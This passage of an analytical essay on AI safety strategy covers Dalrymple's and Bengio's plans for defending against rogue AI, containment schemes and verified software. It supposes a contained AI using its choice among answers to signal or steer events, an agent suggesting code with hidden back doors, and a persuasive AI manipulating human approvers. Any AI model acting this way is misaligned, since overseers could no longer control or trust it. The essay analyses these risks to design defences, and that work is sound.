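The plan depended on four hypotheses: that people could understand a world model accurate enough to use in ending the acute risk period, that a limited list of prohibitions would be enough for safety, that a verifier could check a highly capable policy, and that designers could confine the policy to a fixed period so that it did not entrench itself.

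Dalrymple believed that if any hypothesis was false, people would discover this before deployment, and the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right for the verifier, because nobody would deploy the policy without a proof. It is much less clear for the world model and the prohibitions, because if either leaves out something vital, a verifier can still issue a valid proof, and people may learn of the omission only after deployment.

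### How far a list of prohibitions can go

Dalrymple calls the claim about prohibitions the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, after "deontic", the philosophical term for what concerns duties and permissions. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable measures of a possible future such that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero, and that existing science offers a feasible way to keep them there.

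*Safety First*, an online collection of Dalrymple's statements that he endorsed, gives the example that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. For AI, Dalrymple hoped to use boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. A system that kept those boundaries intact could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary and the system would have to cross it.

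This makes the specification shorter, but a forcible pivotal act would be hard to fit into it. If the rule also protected property, a system that obeyed it could not disable anyone's chips and would have to protect people by other means.

A footnote in Dalrymple's post shows how a list of prohibitions on causing harm can become a duty to prevent harm by others, and so require a pivotal deployment. For an initial period, while the system built "planetary-scale infrastructure", the measures would count only harm added by its own actions. After that, they would apply to the whole future, whoever caused the harm. If one measure were the chance of an engineered pandemic, a terrorist group already planning one would not count against the system at first. Later it would, so the system could meet its specification only if it had made such attacks very unlikely.

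In a comment on the post, Dalrymple said he would prefer AI that people could trust as they trust a virtuous person. He feared that someone would build AGI first unless a simpler defensive system delayed it.

### Bengio's defensive laboratories

Bengio (2023) reaches a similar idea in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* by considering the limits of regulation. He expects good rules to greatly reduce the risk from rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. But some countries would have weak rules, some companies and armies would cut corners, and criminals would ignore the rules. He concludes that humanity needs a "Plan B", which is research on safe AI that can defend people against an AI more intelligent than they are.

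He proposes a network of laboratories in several democracies to do this research. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent nonprofits whose only mission was defence against rogue AIs. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation, linked to a body such as the United Nations, would coordinate them and set safety standards. The laboratories would share their discoveries with one another but keep the defensive methods secret, so that an attacker could not design around them.

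The network is supposed to survive the failure of any one member. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, or its government turned authoritarian, the others would have systems at least as capable. This is a strong answer to the worry about one company acting alone. But laboratories that share their methods also share any mistakes in them, and every new member is another place secrets can leak from. If each of five laboratories had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%.

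Such a network might never end the acute risk period. Bengio wants the defensive AIs to stay more intelligent than any rogue AI, so the laboratories would have to stay ahead for as long as other people kept improving their own AIs. A laboratory whose AI can defeat a rogue system's cyberattack can probably also carry one out, so the rule against seeking dominance is important.

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI gives the system no such role, because it takes no actions. But Bengio and colleagues want researchers to use it to find out whether and how anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent. They would not trust an ordinary AI agent with this work, since it might suggest code with hidden back doors. They want the answer because a safe superintelligent agent "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", as treaties and regulations cannot remove the risk entirely.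 Bengio's Plan B therefore remains in the later work, but as a possible use of a second system that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Strength, specification and the way back

For a pivotal deployment to protect the world, five premises have to be true:

1. The safe system is strong enough to stop the others or withstand them.
2. People can specify what it should do.
3. The world model predicts how the people it acts against will respond.
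4. The guarantee lasts as long as the deployment needs it.
5. The operator is legitimate and remains so.

The safety tax counts against the first premise, because it does not apply to rivals. One commenter on Critch's post suggested that a leading safe project could protect people through vaccines, deterrence and help with agreements, without shutting anyone down. The commenter later conceded that the project's caution might let less careful projects overtake it.

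Dalrymple proposes keeping the most powerful system contained while still using its intelligence. He describes the method in *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview recorded after he joined ARIA. Engineers give the contained AI an exact mathematical problem, and it must return a solution and a proof that the solution is correct and unique. A checker inside the container examines the proof, and only the solution comes out.

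Uniqueness matters because an AI with several correct answers to choose from could use its choice to send a message or influence events. A problem about when to charge a battery can have a single best answer, but a plan for stopping rival developers rarely would, since versions with slightly different timing or methods would be equally good. The method therefore suits designing many narrow tools better than planning a single act as large as the one Yudkowsky describes.

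The specification raises a related problem because it normally assumes that the system can return to safety. In the interview, Dalrymple explains that before every step, each narrow tool would check that it would very probably stay in a recoverable state, meaning one from which its backup controller could still keep things safe. Engineers could then argue by induction that a tool that starts in a recoverable state will, with high probability, remain in one.

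A grid controller can usually find a recoverable state nearby, but an operation to disable the world's AI chips might have none once it begins. If the backup stopped the operation halfway, it could not repair the chips already destroyed, and the owners of the remaining chips would have been warned. People would have to specify in advance which half-finished outcomes were acceptable, and there may be none.

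### Predicting people who do not want to be stopped

A deployment intended to change what other people do is the hardest kind to model, because a rival who learns of the plan will change its own, whereas a storm's course doesn't depend on the forecast. The world model would have to cover executives, generals and their AI systems in a situation that has never occurred. Some of those AI systems might be about as capable as the one whose actions the verifier is checking.

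Checking the plan against a set of possible reactions fails here for the same reason it failed for tools that attackers might misuse. If even one government might respond with nuclear weapons, the check rules out every plan to disable that government's data centres, unless engineers leave that reaction out of the set, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Engineers could instead assign the reaction a probability. Suppose the specification limits the total chance of catastrophe to 1%, and a deployment that provokes no retaliation leaves a risk of 0.5%. The plan then passes only if the chance of catastrophic retaliation is below about 0.5%, and there is no record of similar operations from which to estimate that chance.

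A guardrail built from Scientist AI would face the same difficulty. The probability of harm given an action is the joint probability of the harm and the action, divided by the probability of the action. When the action is extremely improbable, a tiny error in the joint probability becomes a large error in the estimated risk. If the system gives an action a probability of one in a million and misjudges the joint probability by one in 100 million, its risk estimate is off by one percentage point. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that the guardrail reject questions whose premise is very improbable, especially if harm could result. That rule might well cover a proposal to disable the world's AI chips.

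Outsiders can judge whether a deployment is legitimate only if they can read its specification and assumptions, but publishing these also reveals them to opponents. If a certificate assumed that no undeclared site had more than 1,000 chips, an opponent would know that building a larger undeclared site would break that assumption. Keeping the assumptions secret, as Bengio wanted for defensive methods, would prevent the public from judging whether the deployment is legitimate.

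The best reply is to restrict the system to defensive tasks. A proof about software can cover every message an attacker might send, so engineers do not have to predict which one the attacker will choose. Similarly, a vaccine's effect does not depend on why someone released the virus. For such tasks, the world model has to describe the thing being protected, which is much easier than describing an opponent's mind. The opponent can still look for an unprotected target, so a defensive deployment ends the acute risk period only if the defences cover every route to catastrophe.

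### How long, and on whose authority

Short deployments are easier to guarantee, and the Open Agency Architecture used short-lived systems for its detailed work. But Dalrymple thought the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for decades. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation other researchers wrote after talking to him, describes a more modest hope, that the prohibitions would keep people safe for a few weeks until someone found a better solution. According to the extract in *Safety First*, it also warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky because the system would have so much influence.

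Frequent recertification does not remove this difficulty, because the small risks in each period add up. If the world model had up to a 0.1% chance of failing each week, the assurance that it would not fail over 12 years would be only about 54%.

The system could instead do something with a lasting effect and then shut down. Software that has been proved correct stays correct until someone changes it or the hardware malfunctions. But factories can replace destroyed chips, so a short deployment against chips would have to deal with the factories too. Short deployments therefore work much better for defence than for taking away other people's capabilities.

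A deployment must be legitimate, which no verifier can check. Dalrymple's coalition would vote on the policy, and Bengio's laboratories would watch one another. Both arrangements are better than one company acting on its own judgement, but they are slower, and a lead of a few months may not be long enough for several governments to reach a decision. Both also represent only their members, so people in countries outside the coalition would live with the results of a deployment they had no vote on.

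Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio thinks a safe method could still be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero has recruited a prominent board for this reason. A board may restrain the laboratory it oversees, but it cannot provide the second and third laboratories that his 2023 proposal relied on in case the first failed.

### Which agendas still need one

The Open Agency Architecture depended on a pivotal deployment because its purpose was to end the acute risk period. In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note calling the draft largely outdated and directing readers to his thesis for ARIA.

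The thesis kept a version of the idea. Dalrymple's theory of change for ARIA names defence against "potential future rogue AIs" as one eventual use of systems with quantitative guarantees. Within 15 years, this defence was supposed to reduce the risk enough that people could safely use superhuman AI agents without the restrictions. ARIA's game depends on this defence because the safe path is burdensome and has to end at some point. The programme's planned demonstrations, in areas such as grids and clinical trials, did not depend on it, since they would have been useful even if nobody built it.

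A commenter on *Safety First* had understood the original plan as building an AI just powerful enough for "ethical global non-proliferation", so that rogue AIs would never exist. The thesis seemed instead to describe a good enough AI defending people against bad ones. Preventing rogue AIs requires overcoming the people who might build them. Defence avoids attacking anyone, but the defending system has to be strong enough to withstand whatever those people build. The commenter doubted that it could withstand an arbitrarily powerful AI.

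By the time of the podcast interview, Dalrymple was describing many defensive projects rather than a single decisive act. He described a "critical period" in which AI is too dangerous to release but people can still contain it. They could use the contained AI to design bug-free software, or factories for devices that detect new pathogens in the air of every aeroplane. These would help society withstand a rogue AI that appeared later. He expected the period to span six or seven tenfold increases in effective computing power. That would take six or seven years assuming tenfold growth each year, as he did, but only about three if growth were a hundredfold each year. After that, he thought it would be hubris to try to contain the system at all.

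ARIA has since taken the programme further in this direction by turning to resilience. In January 2026, Dalrymple was pessimistic about the timing of the science, which also suggests that he no longer expects a guaranteed system to end the acute risk period.

Bengio's agenda allows for a pivotal deployment but does not depend on one. The predictor in LawZero's 2026 safety case would be useful even if the safe superintelligent agent that Bengio and colleagues describe were impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues' general framework also applies to a grid controller whether or not anyone ends the acute risk period.

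None of this refutes Yudkowsky's argument about developers who give no guarantee. An agenda without a pivotal deployment still needs either governments that restrain those developers or a society that can survive what they release.

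## Making society harder to harm

A society can survive the AI systems that careless developers release if most attacks on it fail and the rest do limited damage. Resilience means protecting the targets of attacks rather than controlling the attackers. If a power company runs control software that nobody can break into, it is safe from that kind of attack by criminals, foreign armies and runaway AI agents. The company does not have to identify the attackers, persuade them to seek a safety guarantee or wait for a treaty.

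Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that making society harder to harm becomes more important with time. As training gets cheaper, more developers acquire each capability, and controls on who may build or use it weaken. Society can still discourage harmful use, make attacks fail, or limit the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, these measures might be criminal penalties, secure software and backup generators for hospitals.

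Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a related approach, "defensive accelerationism", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. He prefers defences that work without a central authority deciding who the bad actors are.

### Removing flaws that nobody has found

Most software security consists of finding flaws and fixing them one at a time. Suppose a program has 40 unknown flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^40, or about 99%. If the defenders fix 30 of the flaws first, the chance is still about 65%, because the attacker needs only one.

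A proof can remove a whole class of flaws at once. If 36 of the 40 flaws let an attacker read or write memory the program should not use, a proof that the program never accesses such memory rules out all 36, including those nobody has noticed. The other four still give the attacker a 34% chance, so the benefit depends on how much the specification covers.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested this approach in the 2010s in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Kathleen Fisher, whom ARIA named as its next chief executive in 2025, led it. One of the programme's main components was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. In one test, hired attackers started with control of the camera software on a Boeing helicopter and tried to reach the flight controls. They could not get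 out of the camera's compartment, even though the camera software was unverified. Ammann notes that the verified components also withstood sustained attacks on other systems.

The original 2009 seL4 proof established that the kernel's C code always does what its specification requires, which rules out crashes and memory errors. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work also checked the compiled code and proved that one program cannot read or change another's data without permission. These proofs do not cover an attacker who infers secrets by timing the processor.

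Verification on this scale took a great deal of labor. The original proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, to verify 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). ARIA's estimate is 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At those rates, verifying a million lines would take between 2,300 and 2,900 person-years.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

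AI can now do much of this work, and the proof checker catches its mistakes, as Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example so far, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Developers already test these libraries by fuzzing, or running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that the code meets them. The proofs cover 239 entry points and run to about 180 million lines, according to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read.

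For each test program, the proof shows that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program crash with a memory error. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of flaws that fuzzing had missed. An attacker would need an input of nearly 64 megabytes and over 2 gigabytes of memory to trigger one of these flaws, which was in an image decoder.

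The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a simulated Linux environment. Most laptops and phones use other chips. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but the same library compiled for a laptop needs a new proof. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude proved the stronger property, that the code follows a published standard, for the Linux kernel's version of zlib.

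Other teams have begun to fill these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the usual chip design for PCs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for the ARM chips common in phones. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). As a check, the researchers put two old flaws back into the code, and the agents proved both versions insecure.

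Even with this proof, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library. The proof assumes that the basic cryptographic operations work, as Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) explains. Someone who takes control of the phone can still read the messages on its screen.

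The trusted parts do sometimes contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the program ran on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that AI also found flaws in the Rust compiler and in Caliptra, a chip component that checks a device's firmware before it runs.

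People can also choose the wrong specification. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write specifications may create a false sense of security. If an AI misunderstands what a program is for, it can write a mistaken specification and a valid proof that the program meets it.

### Protecting systems that nobody replaces

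Verified software protects only the people who install it. Much of the equipment in power stations and waterworks runs old code, and its owners may have no plans to change it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI infer what an old program is supposed to do, settle the details with the people who rely on it, and write a verified replacement. Inferring the purpose is the hard part, because other machines may depend on behaviour that looks like a mistake. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, and recommends making concrete plans to get the verified code adopted.

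ARIA's proposed firewall would leave the old equipment in place. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple called it the leading candidate for a first demonstration of the programme's tools. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet. A verified firewall at each end could protect such a connection even if the machines behind it had many flaws. Engineers might prove, for example, that the firewall blocks every message without a valid signature and that no message can crash it. Ammann's 2026 plan made cybersecurity the programme's initial focus, partly because AI had become better at attacking computer systems.

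A firewall like this does not check whether a correctly signed command is safe, so an intruder who reached the control room by another route could send signed commands to open every circuit breaker. A specification that rejected these commands would also need a model of the grid.

New hardware can protect old programs too. A design called CHERI attaches limits to each pointer, the value a program uses to find data in memory, and the chip blocks any access outside those limits. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) explains that existing C and C++ programs need only minimal changes to run on it. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes how researchers checked a small processor based on this design against its specification. The protection stops over two thirds of memory vulnerabilities, but operators have to buy new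 chips to get it.

The easiest measure may be to delete or block code that nobody needs. Anthropic argues that this reduces the risk from all the unknown flaws in that code at once. After Anthropic reported unnecessary exposure in OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, the developers made about 20% of the code unreachable for users who had not logged in, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Deleting or blocking code doesn't require proving anything about it, and it works on old software.

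### Screening orders for DNA

Dalrymple and colleagues also apply the idea outside software. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and an attacker could order it to make a virus. They propose that an AI system check each sequence before a supplier makes it. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept those that benefit health. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease, and the system would verify that the risk from each sequence stayed below a cautious limit.

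This could catch a dangerous design that resembles nothing on a list of known threats, if the model predicted its effects. Biologists may be a long way from building such a model, as the earlier dispute over DNA synthesisers showed. Unless suppliers shared their records, an attacker could also order a sequence in harmless-looking pieces from several of them, much as users can split up a harmful question.

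Suppliers who do not screen are a more basic problem. Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen perfectly, and the attacker tries them in random order. If a refusal has no consequences, the attacker always gets the DNA eventually. If each refusal carries a 50% chance of arrest, the attacker succeeds about 36% of the time. Persuading a ninth supplier to screen lowers that to 20%. But an attacker who knows which supplier does not screen will order from it first, so screening by the other nine makes no difference.

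Verified software makes a hospital safer even if no other hospital installs it. But a DNA supplier that screens its orders does not protect even its own staff from a virus made with another supplier's DNA. Screening therefore needs nearly as broad an agreement as a rule for AI developers. It should be easier to enforce, since there are fewer DNA suppliers than people who can download a model, though laboratories that can make their own DNA would also have to comply.

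### Attacks on bodies, buildings and beliefs

Other biological defences do not depend on control of the supply. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and air filters prevent 60% of infections wherever people install them. With filters everywhere, each case leads to 0.8 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If the filters cover only the places where half of the infections happen, each case leads to 1.4 new ones. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases then produces about 2,900 new cases in its tenth round of infection, compared with about 102,000 without filters. Partial adoption does not stop the disease, but it gives people time to make a vaccine. These figures are estimates, not proofs, because they depend on how people behave and on a virus nobody has seen yet.

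Physical attacks are hard to rule out because a saboteur can cut a cable or shoot at a transformer, however good the software is. Spare parts and duplicate lines limit the damage from both sabotage and storms. An attacker can also bribe an employee or trick one into giving up a password. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous command makes such attacks harder, but a persuasive AI could manipulate both of them.

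Persuasion aimed at the public is even harder to defend against. A verifier can reject a malformed network message, but it can't reject manipulation because no one has a mathematical definition that separates manipulation from honest argument. Buterin points to Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows a correction to a post only when users who usually disagree with each other rate the correction helpful. Such tools may help people notice false claims, but they do much less against the selective use of true facts or manipulation in private conversations.

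This kind of resilience does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a secure power grid, for example, would work just as well in an economy that no longer depended on its citizens.

### Whether attackers gain faster

Bostrom (2019) gives the pessimistic view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Bostrom thinks nobody can be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim to know that it contains one.

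The argument is strongest where many people can attack and each successful attack is terrible. Suppose a billion people could use a weapon this destructive, and one in a million tried each year. If defences stopped 99% of the 1,000 attempts, ten would still succeed each year. To keep successes below one a century, they would have to stop more than 99.999%. Bostrom therefore looks to very effective policing and global governance, although he also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

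Software may be easier to defend against attacks than people are against viruses, because people can redesign a program but can't redesign the human body to resist every virus. In May 2026, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with help from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

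But defenders, unlike attackers, have to repair the flaws they find. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had fixed, about one in eight. Many reports were recent, so more fixes will follow, but a released fix protects users only once they install it. Some volunteers who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to slow down. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 30, its backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 70 a month, and attackers with similar AI can find the same flaws.

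Attackers have been improving too. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) notes that by early 2026 Claude models could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks of dozens of computers using only standard tools. By May, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

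One experiment suggests an advantage that defenders could keep. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known logic errors, which are violations of the rules a program is supposed to follow. It found 11 from the source code alone, and 20 when also given the rule that each error broke. Defenders who write down their rules can give them to their AI, while attackers often have to infer them. The advantage may shrink, since the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rules. It had probably seen some of the errors in training, but it also found five of the nine that no model recognised, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of those nine.

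Verification would change the race between attackers and defenders more than faster patching would, because code proved free of a certain kind of flaw has none for attackers to find, however capable their AI becomes. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes this argument. Galois, the firm behind it, sells verification and so has an interest in the argument, but it is sound within each proof's assumptions. The danger lies in the years before verified code is widespread. Attackers can use new models at once, while a power company may take a decade to replace its controllers. Attackers could also use the same proof tools to find flaws in unverified software, since a failed proof can reveal where a flaw is.

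### What governments would still have to do

Operators, like developers, underspend on safety when other people bear most of the damage. Suppose a verified firewall costs a power company £2 million a year and prevents attacks that would cost the company an average of £1 million a year and the public £30 million. The company would lose £1 million a year by installing it. A regulator could require the firewall, or a court could make the company pay for the blackouts it failed to prevent. In the plan, Ammann treats how verified software would come into everyday use as an open question, and mentions commercial sales and industry partnerships as possible routes.

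A country can make such rules without waiting for its rivals. Its regulator would have to impose the rules and also update them, because every change to verified code needs a new proof. Apple, which has verified a cryptographic library, has to be conservative about updating it, according to Inc. Russia.

Defenders also need capable AI, and Hugging Face could not get it from closed models during the July attack. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security teams versions of its models with fewer restrictions. The least restricted tier is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members, so a waterworks in a country on poor terms with Washington might not qualify. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier argues that decisions about releasing such models are not one company's responsibility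 alone, and calls for independent audits and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

Buterin would rather avoid central control, but he does not rely on defence alone. He regards verification as an important protection against cyberattacks but not a complete solution. In a January 2025 follow-up to his essay, he supported making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare. That would require control over chips in nearly every country, including those that had already secured their own infrastructure.
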